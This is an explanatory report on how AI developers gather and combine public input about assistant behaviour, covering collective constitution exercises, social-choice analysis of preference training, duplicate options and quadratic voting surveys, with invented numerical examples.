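# Asking the public how AI should behave: points, comparisons, ballots and the representation of minorities

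## What is collected, and what is done with it

Public input on AI behaviour means asking the public how an AI system should act when good aims conflict, then combining their answers into something a developer can use. The systems are mostly assistants built on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to reply in ordinary language. Participants may divide points among values such as caution and frankness, choose between two replies, or vote on proposed rules.

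In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that connects public input to decisions about AI, ran an early exercise with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. CIP's *AI Risk Prioritization* reports that a demographically representative group of 1,000 Americans ranked and submitted endings to a sentence about making AI safe for the public. OpenAI committed to considering the results and responding to them, but not to following them.

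### Why developers ask

Suppose a user asks whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. An assistant can set out both sides without choosing one, or weigh the evidence and commit to an answer. Knowing more economics would improve either reply, but it would not settle which one the user should get. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues more generally that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success is objective, but does not determine how to trade one value against another.

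The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. It separates hard rules, which no user can override, from defaults, which are what the model does when the user has not asked for anything different. Users can request another tone or a firmer opinion, but many never will, so whoever set the default has in effect chosen for them. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) argues, roughly, that no single set of behaviours will suit everyone and personalisation helps, but defaults remain powerful, so the public should help shape them.

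The other motive is legitimacy, since companies currently write these documents themselves. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an 84-page "constitution" in January 2026 and that Microsoft published a code of conduct in September. Anthropic consulted more than a dozen outside reviewers. One of them, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted that the company does not claim its text comes from the governed, as a legal constitution would. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) argues that no democratic body has the authority to determine the principles and that only public mechanisms could supply that authority. If that is right, a consultation can give a developer good information about what people want without conferring any authority, because the developer can still ignore the results.

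### What the answers become

Developers and researchers turn the answers into written principles, scoring criteria or training data.

Written principles are the easiest kind of input to trace from collection to use. In Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced, the developer writes a plain-text document of values and trains the model to follow it. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages. The model first learns from replies revised against excerpts of the document. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model towards replies that earn a higher score, which is based on the document instead of human labels. In 2023 Anthropic and CIP tried the method with a text from the public. They invited about 1,000 Americans, a representative sample by age, gender, income and geography, to contribute principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence*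 (2026) reports that the researchers reduced the suggestions to 75 principles, which overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own, so roughly half of the content depended on who wrote it. A model trained on the public text matched the original on performance benchmarks and showed less bias.

In 2025, OpenAI gathered public views on its Model Spec less directly, by asking about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explain their choices. The participants did not comment on the document itself. A separate AI model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models used these disagreements to draft changes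 to the document. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside. Nobody checked the final wording with the participants, so getting from their rankings to the new text involved a good deal of interpretation.

A scoring criterion is narrower than a principle because it describes what a good reply to one prompt should do or avoid. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) built sets of these criteria from the same OpenAI study. For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10 and could add their own. A positive rating meant "do this", a negative rating meant "avoid this", and the size of the rating showed how much the person cared. A reply's score depends on which criteria it meets. When the team tested the scores on newly written replies, individual raters preferred the higher-scored of two replies a little over 60% of the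 time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The team released the criteria in two versions. The full version averages 15.4 criteria per prompt, some of which contradict each other. The core version keeps at most four per prompt that are highly rated and compatible with each other, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among the participants. They use the scores to diagnose how models behave. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) presents a method for also using public input in training. The public sets objectives, experts write rules of behaviour to achieve them, and those rules supply the reward, which is the number that training increases.

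Developers can also train a model on the public's answers directly, without first turning them into a written statement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate replies, and the developer fits a reward model, a scoring function that predicts which replies people will prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce replies that score well. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 ratings of this kind from the public dataset PRISM, given by 1,396 participants to replies from 21 models. The ratings varied with features that the accompanying survey did not ask about, such as length and formatting, so a model trained on such ratings could learn preferences that no participant had stated.

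Beltoft and colleagues prefer written documents because people can read, cite and argue with a principle, whereas a set of comparisons leaves the values unstated. But writing a principle down does not ensure that a model will follow it. Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, the company's internal think tank, said at the Harvard event that he would not claim Claude follows its constitution every time.

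It is doubtful that any of this has changed much in practice. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that touches on the subject, concludes that major developers have explored democratic input without meaningfully adopting it. This is a little unfair to OpenAI, which did announce changes to its Model Spec, though the company decided which changes to make.

### Weights, order and intensity

Every use of the data starts with individual people's priorities. A weight profile is one person's priorities written as numbers, one per value, usually adding up to 100 or to 1. Someone who gives neutrality 40, kindness 35 and brevity 25 has the profile (40, 35, 25).

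A profile records both the order in which a person ranks the values and the intensity of those preferences, meaning how much more one value matters to them than another. The profiles (40, 35, 25) and (90, 8, 2) have the same order, but the first person would give up a little neutrality for a modest gain in kindness, and the second would hardly ever do so.

A fixed total matters because weights are relative. PRISM participants rated the importance of each attribute from 0 to 100 with no limit on the sum, and many ratings were near the top of the scale. Helpfulness averaged 89.6, factual accuracy 88.7 and fluency 86.8. To recover relative priorities, Chen and colleagues had to compare each rating with that participant's average. Thirty-three of the 1,396 people gave all seven attributes the same number, so their ratings showed no relative priorities.

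Comparisons lose information about the strength of people's preferences in another way. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which each person makes a single comparison. A population that is indifferent between two replies then produces the same tally as one split evenly between people who strongly prefer one reply and people who strongly prefer the other.

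### The format and the rule

Anyone who asks the public how AI should behave has to choose an elicitation format and an aggregation rule. The elicitation format is the form in which people state their priorities, such as points, comparisons or ballots. The aggregation rule is the procedure that combines their answers into one result. Changing either can change the outcome, even if nobody's opinion changes.

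Five imaginary people must decide which quality an assistant should put first. Three of them value neutrality at 40, kindness at 35 and brevity at 25. The other two value them at 5, 50 and 45. The totals below are calculated from these invented figures.

| Elicitation format | Aggregation rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name one favourite | Add up the votes | **Neutrality 3**, kindness 2, brevity 0 |
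| Divide 100 points | Add up the points | **Kindness 205**, brevity 165, neutrality 130 |
| Compare every pair | Count each person's judgement separately | **Kindness 7**, neutrality 6, brevity 2 |
| Compare every pair | Count only the majority's verdict on each pair | **Neutrality 2**, kindness 1, brevity 0 |

Neutrality wins the vote on favourites because three of the five people put it first. Points show that those three only slightly prefer neutrality to kindness, while the other two give neutrality almost nothing, so kindness wins when the points are added up. With comparisons, the winner depends on how they are counted. All five people prefer kindness to brevity, which gives kindness five wins if every judgement counts but only one if each pair is decided by majority, the same as neutrality then gets for beating kindness by three to two.

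### Social choice theory

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine people's differing preferences into a collective decision. It has traditionally dealt with elections and committees. Theorists state a property that a reasonable procedure ought to have and then prove which procedures have it. One such property is unanimity, which requires that if everybody prefers one option to another, the collective result ranks them the same way. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review by An and Du (2026), notes that many attractive properties are incompatible with one another. The theory therefore offers no rule that is best in every respect, but it can show which properties each rule lacks.

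Researchers applied the theory to AI because AI training already used aggregation rules, though often nobody had examined them as such. Standard reward modelling treats the people who label replies as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared judgement. Halpern and colleagues argue that when people hold different values, there is no shared judgement to estimate, and fitting one score to everyone means choosing between their values.

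They also identify the voting rule behind the usual fitting method, which is called Bradley-Terry. Given unlimited comparisons and a free choice of score for every reply, the method ranks replies exactly as the Borda count does. A reply's Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins against a randomly drawn rival, which is the kind of counting that gave kindness its seven wins. But many developers first clean the data by reducing the labels on each pair to the majority's verdict and discarding the rest as noise. This changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks replies by the number of majority contests they win and which put neutrality first.

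Mathematicians knew about the link with Borda well before chatbots. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) credits it to a 2009 paper by Anderson and colleagues and cites a 2024 restatement for RLHF by Siththaranjan and colleagues. It also cites two 2024 position papers, one by Conitzer and colleagues and one by Dai and Fleisig, that urged researchers to use social choice to study alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

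Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, extend the argument beyond feedback on replies to decisions about whether to build a system at all, which data to collect and what to optimise. People have conflicting preferences about these decisions, and developers usually combine those preferences implicitly or not at all. Bachmann and colleagues acknowledge that a formal rule works only on the preferences it is given, and that finding the people whose preferences were never collected takes other kinds of work.

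### One hundred people

An example with 100 invented people shows how a result can go wrong for some of them. They weigh three values: caution (avoiding harm, even at some loss of usefulness), candour (saying plainly what is true, even when it is unwelcome) and deference to the user (doing what the user asks, in the way the user asks). Seventy people give these values weights of 60, 30 and 10, in that order, and the other thirty give them 5, 15 and 80. Real opinions vary far more, but two uniform groups make the arithmetic easy to follow.

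The groups rank the values in opposite orders, and the thirty feel more strongly about their top priority, giving it 80 points where the other group gives its own 60. Many requests, such as summarising a harmless article, should get much the same reply under either set of weights. A request for a three-week fasting plan with no warnings is a contested case, meaning that the majority's weights and the minority's weights favour different answers.

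The thirty are an opposed minority, a group smaller than half whose priorities run against the majority's. If they held (50, 35, 15) instead, they would be just as few, but they would share the majority's order and get most of what they wanted under almost any rule. An average can hide an opposed minority completely. OpenAI's figure of 80% agreement could arise because everybody dissents now and then, or because one group dissents nearly all the time, and the two situations call for different remedies. Beltoft and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their proposal for national AI constitutions. They would mark a provision as contested, and print the minority's version beside the main one, only if the disagreement concerns values, survives informed discussion and belongs to an identifiable group rather than scattered individuals.

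A proportional procedure gives a group influence over outcomes in line with its share of the population, so the thirty would get their way in about three out of ten contested cases. The most obvious procedure, averaging everyone's weights for each value into a single profile, can leave an opposed minority with far less influence than that.

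## Deciding what people are asked to weigh

The example of 100 people uses three abstract values: caution, candour and deference. An organiser could instead ask about written principles, such as "warn users before giving advice that could injure them", or show people two replies to the request for a fasting plan and ask which is better. Each kind of question leaves out information that the others can provide.

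### Values, principles and replies

A list of abstract values is short enough to weigh in a few minutes, and it covers situations nobody has thought of yet. But people can agree on a word and mean different things by it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical enough to act on. All three could give helpfulness 40 points yet want different assistants. Asking them again would not reveal the disagreement, because each would answer consistently.

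Written principles are more specific, but they conflict when applied to a real request. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) imagine a user who feels tired and cannot concentrate. Three principles apply: be accurate, refer to experts and reduce the user's anxiety. One possible reply sends the user to a doctor and mentions depression, diabetes and a brain tumour, while another tells them to relax and sleep. Knowing that someone endorses all three principles does not tell us which reply they want.

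*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) summarises three situations that Buyl and colleagues distinguish. In consensus, all the relevant principles favour the same reply; in conflict, at least two favour different replies; and in indifference, none is decisive. In the last two, whoever applies the principles must use their own judgement, so people's approval of a principle is a poor guide to what they want in contested cases. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* suggests that participants discuss how principles apply to specific situations, which would give developers worked examples as well as written principles.

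Participants who compare concrete replies see exactly what the assistant would do, but their choices do not show their reasons. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and two replies that politely ask for clarification. The rater preferred the longer reply, writing that the shorter one sounded dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase the message in English. Someone who saw only the choice would naturally conclude that the rater likes detail.

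Comparing replies also brings out only the problems that occur in those replies. Bell and colleagues counted keywords in people's reasons for preferring one reply to another, and in general statements that PRISM participants wrote about how AI should behave. Words about fairness appeared in 0.7% of the reasons and 11.5% of the statements, and words about safety in 2.5% and 10.7%. The two datasets came from different people doing different tasks, so the gaps are only a rough guide. Some priorities, such as wanting the assistant to treat all users alike, also concern a whole rule rather than one case.

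People can answer any of these questions without having a settled view. Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that this happens most with abstract or value-laden judgements. They examined two datasets of ratings and found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Removing people also changes whose opinions count, so the reversals do not prove that the remaining answers are better. A less drastic precaution is to repeat some questions, reword others and check whether people's answers stay the same.

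### What people say matters and what they reward

Organisers could ask only the abstract question if people's stated values predicted how they judge real replies. Chen and colleagues tested this in their working paper, using the PRISM data from late 2023.

Before talking to any model, participants used sliders to rate statements beginning "It is important that an AI language model...". They then held a median of six conversations. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same message and asked whether an attribute raised scores more among people who had rated it relatively important.

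The result depended on how they measured the attribute. Their planned test used features that a computer can count, such as phrases like "be careful" for safety, and numbers and capitalised words for factual content. On this measure, stated priorities made almost no difference. When a person's stated importance for an attribute was one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) higher, a one-standard-deviation increase in the matching feature added only 0.09 extra rating points on average. The 95% interval ran from −0.08 to 0.25, so the true figure could be zero.

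For another measure, Chen and colleagues took participants' ratings of how well their preferred answers performed on each attribute and averaged them for each model. People who said an attribute mattered to them did favour models that others considered strong on it. The figure was 0.93 points when the researchers tested this measure alone and 0.85 when they tested it alongside the others. It fell to −0.06 when they deliberately matched each priority with the wrong attribute, so the link did not just reflect a general liking for good models.

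Stated priorities therefore carry a little information about the qualities readers perceive. The effect is less than one point on a 100-point scale, whereas a participant's ratings of answers to the same message typically spanned 52 points. Chen and colleagues added the comparison between measures after writing their analysis plan, so it needs repeating on new data.

The countable features are a poor substitute for those qualities. Phrases about caution had almost no relation to how safe people thought an answer was, so a developer who added warnings in response to a high score for safety could easily miss what people wanted. In the example of 100 people, the seventy who give caution 60 points have not said whether they want a warning on the fasting plan, a shorter fast or a refusal.

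The researchers learned more about specific features from more specific requests. Length, which the sliders did not cover, had the strongest association with ratings of any feature they measured, at 5.56 points per standard deviation. Some participants mentioned length in their written comments, and those who asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave it less weight. This held even when Chen and colleagues used only comments from earlier conversations. The same people's relative priorities among the seven attributes added no detectable information about length. An organiser who needs to know how long answers should be is better off asking directly.

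### One principle at a time

When people are asked about written principles, their answers can depend on whether they see the principles singly or together. Bell and colleagues compared two lists of ten principles, each produced with the help of a language model. One list came from Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI), which infers principles from people's choices between replies. The other came from Grounded Constitutional AI (GCAI), which uses people's written reasons for those choices and their general statements about AI. The ICAI list is mostly about clear, detailed answers, while the GCAI list also covers accuracy, impartiality and avoiding harm.

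The researchers recruited 101 adults in the United States and randomly assigned them to one of two surveys. In the first, 51 people compared the complete lists. For their own use, 41 preferred the GCAI list and 10 the ICAI list. For governing AI across the American population, 40 preferred the GCAI list, 10 preferred the ICAI list, and one was undecided.

The other 50 people each rated six principles one at a time, three from each list, on a five-point scale. Their ratings did not show the first group's large preference. Personal agreement averaged 4.57 for the ICAI principles and 4.44 for the GCAI principles, and the scores for governing AI were 4.44 and 4.39. Neither difference was statistically significant, and both slightly favoured the ICAI list, which the first group had rejected. Bell and colleagues also asked about seven other qualities and report a significant difference on one,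 although the intervals in their table exclude zero for two, fairness and resistance to distortion, with the ICAI principles scoring higher on both.

A likely explanation is that almost nobody objects to "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer" on its own, but someone reading the whole ICAI list can see that several other entries repeat the idea and that none mentions truth or harm. Factual accuracy was the most common theme when people explained their choice between the lists, yet the principle about it came only tenth of the twenty when people rated each one separately.

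This matters because organisers may want to assemble a document from the most popular individual principles. In this report's calculation from Bell and colleagues' average scores, seven of the ten highest-rated principles come from the ICAI list, and the ten leave out both "Avoid providing false or harmful information to anyone" and the principle on impartiality. Many of the scores are too close for the exact order to be reliable, but selecting principles by score alone provides no way to correct such an omission.

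The experiment does not isolate the effect of seeing a whole list, because the form of the question changed too. One group chose between two lists, while the other rated single principles that nearly everybody liked, which left little room for differences to appear. A cleaner test would also have people choose between single principles and rate whole lists. The samples were small, and the experiment used only one pair of lists. Even so, it would be unwise to adopt a document just because people liked its parts. Bell and colleagues regard their lists as candidates that the people affected should discuss and ratify.

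### How the list moves the result

Another problem, suggested by the near-duplicates in the ICAI list, is that the number of entries for a value can change how important it appears. Suppose the organisers of the 100-person exercise split candour, a form of honesty, into "tells the truth" and "volunteers bad news", and nobody's opinions change. The table shows the average points under two invented assumptions about how people respond.

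| How candour appears on the list | Caution | Candour in total | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry | 43.5 | **25.5** | 31.0 |
| Two entries, and people divide their old points between them | 43.5 | **25.5** | 31.0 |
| Two entries, and people weight each as heavily as the old one, then scale down to 100 | 33.6 | **40.1** | 26.3 |

In the last row, each of the seventy first gives 60 points to caution, 30 to each half of candour and 10 to deference. That adds up to 130, so they scale every number down to fit the budget, and the thirty do the same with their total of 115. Candour's combined total goes from the lowest to the highest. If people instead divide their old points between the two halves, candour still averages 25.5 overall, but each half averages only 12.75 and may look too minor to keep. Real people could do either, or something in between.

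An approval ballot, on which people mark every option they find acceptable, has a similar weakness. Suppose each person approves any value to which they originally gave at least 15 points, and the two most approved entries go into the final document. When candour is a single entry, all 100 people approve it, 70 approve caution and 30 approve deference, so candour and caution get the two places. If candour is split into two entries and everyone approves both, those entries get 100 approvals each and take both places, leaving out caution even though 70 people still approve it.

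Social choice theorists call such near-identical options clones. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding a copy of an existing option does not change the outcome. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives the example of a group choosing between an Indian and a Chinese restaurant when a second Chinese restaurant is added. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 of 100 people prefer the Indian restaurant to either Chinese one, and everyone prefers the first Chinese restaurant to the second. With only the first two options, the Indian restaurant wins by 60 to 40. With all three, the first Chinese restaurant wins under the Borda count, by 140 pairwise wins to the Indian restaurant's 120, because all 100 people prefer it to its near-copy.

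The same thing can happen in AI training. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that near-duplicate replies can substantially change the scores learned in standard preference training. They propose giving less weight to replies that closely resemble others, and prove that this limits the effect. In a case study, near-duplicates also affected their method less than the standard one, though the study covered one prompt and used language models in place of human raters.

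### Checking the list before using it

The simplest defence is to merge duplicates before anybody votes. Bell and colleagues' method converts each proposed principle into a string of numbers that represents its meaning, groups principles whose numbers are close, and has a language model summarise the most central ones. Somebody still has to set the threshold for closeness, and if it is too loose, a distinct concern disappears into a more popular one.

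Two entries are duplicates if people treat them alike, which similar wording does not reliably show. A pilot can check this by asking people to rank the whole list. If almost everyone ranks "tells the truth" and "volunteers bad news" next to each other, one entry is enough. But some people may want an assistant that never lies and also never raises bad news unasked. They would rank truth-telling above deference and volunteering bad news below it, and merging the entries would hide their view.

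Pilots can also catch unclear wording. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) asked members of the American public, crowdworkers and AI practitioners to choose five of twelve values. After four pilots, the team replaced "non-maleficence" with "safety", and they left out "trust" because it overlapped with transparency and accountability. The public favoured safety, while practitioners chose fairness more often than the public did. The survey predates ChatGPT and concerned systems such as loan and disease predictors, so its rankings are mainly of historical interest, but its preparation is still a useful model.

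Organisers can also test principles against existing data. *C3AI* (2025) describes a method for checking how often a principle favours the reply people chose. The paper compares positively worded principles with negatively worded ones, and principles about traits with principles about behaviour.

Jakesch and colleagues also randomised the order of the values, so that no value had the advantage of always coming first. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but order may matter less than duplication. In the PRISM survey, an attribute's position on the list shifted its average importance by at most 1.4 points out of 100, and Chen and colleagues found no clear evidence of an order effect. However, those participants used separate sliders, and a fixed budget might be more sensitive to order.

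None of these checks will find a value that the organisers never thought to include. Participants can fill such gaps by writing their own statements, as they do on the online platform Polis, but the organisers will then have more near-duplicates to deal with.

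## Fixed budgets of points

Once the list is ready, organisers can give each participant a point budget, a fixed number of points to divide among the entries. The main benefit is that people have to choose, whereas the PRISM participants could rate everything as important. Someone with 100 points can give more to caution only by giving less to candour or deference.

### Linear and quadratic prices

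Suppose each participant has 100 credits to spend on a list of ten principles. With linear points, each point uses one credit. Participants assign points, check how many credits remain and revise until they are satisfied. Someone who cares about a single principle can give it all 100 points, and someone who cares equally about four can give them 25 each. The organisers then add up or average the points for each principle.

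With quadratic cost, n votes for one principle cost n squared credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost the whole budget of 100. Someone who cares about one principle can cast ten votes for it, while someone who cares about four can cast five votes for each, at 25 credits per principle. Software usually shows the cost and the remaining balance, and the organisers add up the votes, not the credits.

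The rising price gives people a reason to spread their votes. With linear points, anyone who wants the largest effect on the totals does best by putting every point on their favourite, since a point has the same effect wherever it goes. With quadratic cost, the tenth vote for a principle costs 19 credits, enough to buy the first four votes for another principle, with three left over. The price of one more vote rises roughly in step with the number already bought, so someone who cares twice as much about caution as about candour does best by casting about twice as many votes for caution as for candour.

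This reasoning comes from quadratic voting, a method of making group decisions in which people originally bought votes with money. *Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a city deciding whether to build bicycle lanes. A resident can buy one vote for $1, two for $4 or three for $9, and the city can later return the money to residents. Surveys instead use credits that are worth nothing elsewhere, so people who cast a vote give up only the other votes they could have cast. Participants who doubt that a developer will act on the result have little reason to work out carefully how to use their credits.

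### How hard an answer pulls on the average

The number of points needed for each weight also affects how far one person can move the average. A weight profile is a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. The arrow's direction shows the person's priorities, and its length shows how strongly their answer affects the average. The length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers, the same calculation that gives the diagonal of a rectangle from its sides. The table shows this calculation for the two people above.

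| Answer | Linear points | Length | Quadratic votes | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on one principle | 100 | **100** | 10 | **10** |
| An even split over four | 25 each | **50** | 5 each | **10** |

With linear points, the single-minded person's arrow is twice as long as the other person's, but with quadratic cost the two are equally long. Under the budget rule in *Organize, Then Vote* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the squares of a person's votes may not add up to more than their credits. Anyone who spends all 100 credits therefore has an arrow of length 10, the square root of 100, however they divide the credits. Someone who leaves credits unspent has a shorter arrow.

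Equal length is only one way to define equal influence. With linear points, both people hand out 100 points, but with quadratic cost, the second person casts 20 votes and the first casts 10. An even split can also have a long arrow without affecting the ranking, because it would raise all four of those principles equally if they were the whole list.

In the example of 100 people, each of the seventy has a profile of (60, 30, 10), with a length of about 68. Each of the thirty has a profile of (5, 15, 80), with a length of about 82, so linear points give members of the minority a slightly stronger pull. If everyone instead cast quadratic votes in proportion to the same weights, and the software allowed fractions of a vote, every profile would have a length of 10. Caution's share of the total would rise from 43.5% to 45.5%, and deference's share would fall from 31.0% to 28.4%. Quadratic voting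 therefore helps the minority less than linear points do in this example, despite its reputation for helping minorities with strong feelings.

Quadratic cost also makes it more important to merge near-duplicates on the list beforehand. Someone who cares only about candour can buy ten votes for it with 100 credits. If the organisers split candour into "tells the truth" and "volunteers bad news", the same person can buy seven votes for each with 98 credits, for a total of 14. With linear points, they would have 100 to give in either case.

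### What zero means

If points cannot be negative, a zero can mean that someone does not care about a principle or that they object to it. A low score can be ambiguous too. The thirty people who give caution 5 points may find it slightly useful, or they may find warnings patronising and want as few as possible.

Suppose ten people consider whether an assistant should add moral comments to its answers. Three give the idea 20 points each, three do not care and four dislike it. The total is 60 points, which looks like modest support. Now suppose they can instead cast quadratic votes for or against the idea. If the three supporters each cast four votes for it and the four opponents each cast four against, it loses by 16 votes to 12.

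The quadratic surveys run by Quarfoot and colleagues and by Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (*Who cares?*, 2024) all let respondents vote against an entry for the same number of points as a vote in favour. The negative ratings in the CoVal study served a similar purpose, though without a budget. Votes against are most useful when the entries are specific, because plenty of people might oppose an assistant that volunteers bad news, while hardly anyone opposes honesty in general.

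Organisers who allow votes against a principle should publish the totals for and against separately. If half of the participants each cast four votes for a principle and the other half each cast four against it, the net result is zero, the same as if nobody had voted on it.

Even when people can vote against options, a small number of votes may not reflect an opinion. Quarfoot and colleagues found unexpectedly few zeros and suspected that some people had spent leftover credits on issues they were neutral about. Someone who buys nine votes for one option and four for another has spent 97 of their 100 credits, and can use the last three to buy single votes on three other options. Those votes could express mild opinions or just a wish to use up the budget. Quarfoot and colleagues suggest selling fractions of a vote or letting people save unused credits.

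### Do quadratic votes show how much people care?

The theory of quadratic voting implies that the number of votes people buy reflects how strongly they feel. Researchers tested this in surveys published between 2017 and 2024, mostly about American politics and public spending. They compared quadratic votes with Likert items, which are questions answered on a scale from strong opposition to strong support.

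In February 2016, Quarfoot and colleagues asked registered American voters about ten proposals, including a ban on abortion and a higher minimum wage. They randomly assigned 1,095 people to a seven-point Likert survey, 1,048 to a quadratic survey with 100 credits, and 1,055 to both. People in the quadratic-only group took 132 seconds on average and revised their answers about five times, compared with 102 seconds and about one revision in the Likert-only group. Completion rates were similar, at 65% and 68%.

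The researchers then asked participants which issues they would like more information about, so that they could take action. Among people strongly in favour of a proposal, about 42% asked for information in each format. With quadratic voting, supporters who had cast four or more votes asked more often than those who had cast three, so the votes did separate the keener supporters from the rest. But asking only required ticking a box, so this is weak evidence about what people would do.

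Cavaillé and colleagues tested behaviour more seriously. In October 2018 they surveyed 3,551 American adults from a panel designed to represent the population, again about ten policies. They randomly assigned each person to answer Likert items, Likert items followed by a question about how important the issue was to them personally, or a quadratic voting survey with 100 credits. Participants could then promise part of a possible $100 lottery prize to a group campaigning for or against gun control or immigration. Four months later, 1,569 of them took part in a second round, in which they could write to their senators about abortion and the minimum wage.

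Quadratic votes predicted donations significantly better than Likert answers did. In the second round, votes were at least twice as strongly linked to behaviour as Likert answers were on all four measures, but the smaller sample made those estimates less precise. According to the abstract, adding the importance question to the Likert items also helped, but the improvement was not statistically significant on any of the six measures across the two rounds. The second round also showed no reliable difference between quadratic voting and Likert plus importance.

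On the Likert scale, most people strongly supported equal pay for women, so their answers hardly differed. But when Cavaillé and colleagues grouped participants by the number of quadratic votes they had cast for equal pay, the groups with more votes contained a higher proportion of women. An organiser could use the same approach to find out who cares most about a principle that almost everybody endorses.

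Comparisons between people are still rough. Cavaillé and colleagues point out that two people who each cast three votes for a proposal may not care about it equally. Everyone gets the same budget, including people with no strong feelings about anything on the list. The number of votes for an option also depends on the other options on the list, so organisers should not compare totals from surveys with different lists.

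Quadratic voting also had a higher dropout rate in this experiment (6%, compared with 1% for the other formats). Cavaillé and colleagues found no evidence that party or ideology predicted who dropped out, which is reassuring for a political survey. But people who give up on a complicated form might also want something different from an AI assistant, such as simpler answers.

### The budget or the price?

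Unlike a Likert survey, a quadratic survey gives respondents a fixed budget of points, and each extra vote on an item uses more points than the last. An organiser choosing between linear and quadratic points needs to know whether the second difference matters.

The Crowd Dynamics Lab, a research group that studies quadratic surveys, addressed this in a 2022 summary of its work. It had run two experiments on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. One was about which social causes the government should fund, and the other was about aspects of watching videos. Participants also said how much of a possible $35 lottery prize they would donate towards each option. Quadratic answers matched these donations better than Likert answers did, and medium and large budgets worked better than small ones.

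A third experiment tested the budget and the quadratic cost separately. One version had a budget with linear costs, and another had quadratic costs with no budget. Neither differed significantly from the Likert scale in how well answers matched donations. The lab concluded that both the budget and the quadratic cost were necessary, though it called the results preliminary.

This is the most direct evidence against ordinary linear points, but it is weak. An experiment can fail to find a difference between linear points and a Likert scale because it has too few participants. Showing that quadratic points work better than linear ones would require a direct comparison of the two. The type of test does not obviously explain the result, because dividing a lottery prize is itself a linear budget, in which every dollar costs a dollar, so one might expect it to favour linear points.

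Later work has not settled the matter. Cheng and colleagues repeat in their 2025 paper that quadratic surveys are more accurate than Likert surveys, but their experiment varied only the screen design and the number of options, and used quadratic cost throughout. Cavaillé and colleagues listed the role of quadratic cost as an open question in 2024, and released software that lets researchers switch between linear and quadratic costs. Quarfoot and colleagues do cite earlier research in which linear budgets led people to concentrate their points on one or two issues, as the theory predicts. An organiser therefore has a theoretical reason to prefer quadratic cost, but little direct evidence that it produces more accurate answers than linear points.

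### The effort of voting

Quadratic voting takes more mental arithmetic than linear points. Reducing an option from nine votes to eight frees 17 credits, which is enough for four votes on an option that had none, but only one more on an option that already had eight. Participants also have to work out what they think about unfamiliar options while keeping track of the budget. In Quarfoot and colleagues' survey, people rated the quadratic version 7.9 out of 10 and the Likert version 8.5, and some complained that the limit stopped them from saying how they really felt.

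Cheng and colleagues designed an interface to make this easier. Participants first see the options one at a time and sort them into those they lean towards, lean against and feel neutral about. They then vote on the sorted list, using menus that show how many points each choice uses. The team compared this interface with a plain list in a laboratory study in which 41 people voted on either 6 or 24 public priorities.

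People who sorted first spent longer on each option and moved around the list less between edits, especially with 24 options. Interviews suggested that they put less effort into operating the survey and more into comparing the options. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as deeper engagement. It could also mean that the interface gave people more to do, and with about ten participants in each version, the study is too small to show which explanation is right. Sorting first is still worth trying with a long list, and some real votes have had far more than 24 options. Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting on 107 bills in 2019, and a Taiwanese government hackathon used it on 136 proposals.

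### Trials with AI users

Inclusive.AI is an online platform where people discuss how an AI system should behave and then vote on changes to it. It borrows its voting methods from decentralised autonomous organisations, online groups whose members vote with digital tokens. In *Aligning AI with Public Values* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2025), 114 American users of generative AI read GPT-4's account of a clip from a 2020 presidential debate. They discussed it with a chatbot and with one another, then voted on whether to leave the model unchanged or have it provide more specific facts, analyse the speakers' emotions or add a way for users to give feedback.

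The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions. Two used quadratic voting and two used weighted voting, in which people divide their tokens and each token counts once, like a linear point. For each method, everyone in one group had the same number of tokens, while in the other group 20% of the people held 80% of the tokens. The unequal split imitated the influence early adopters can have.

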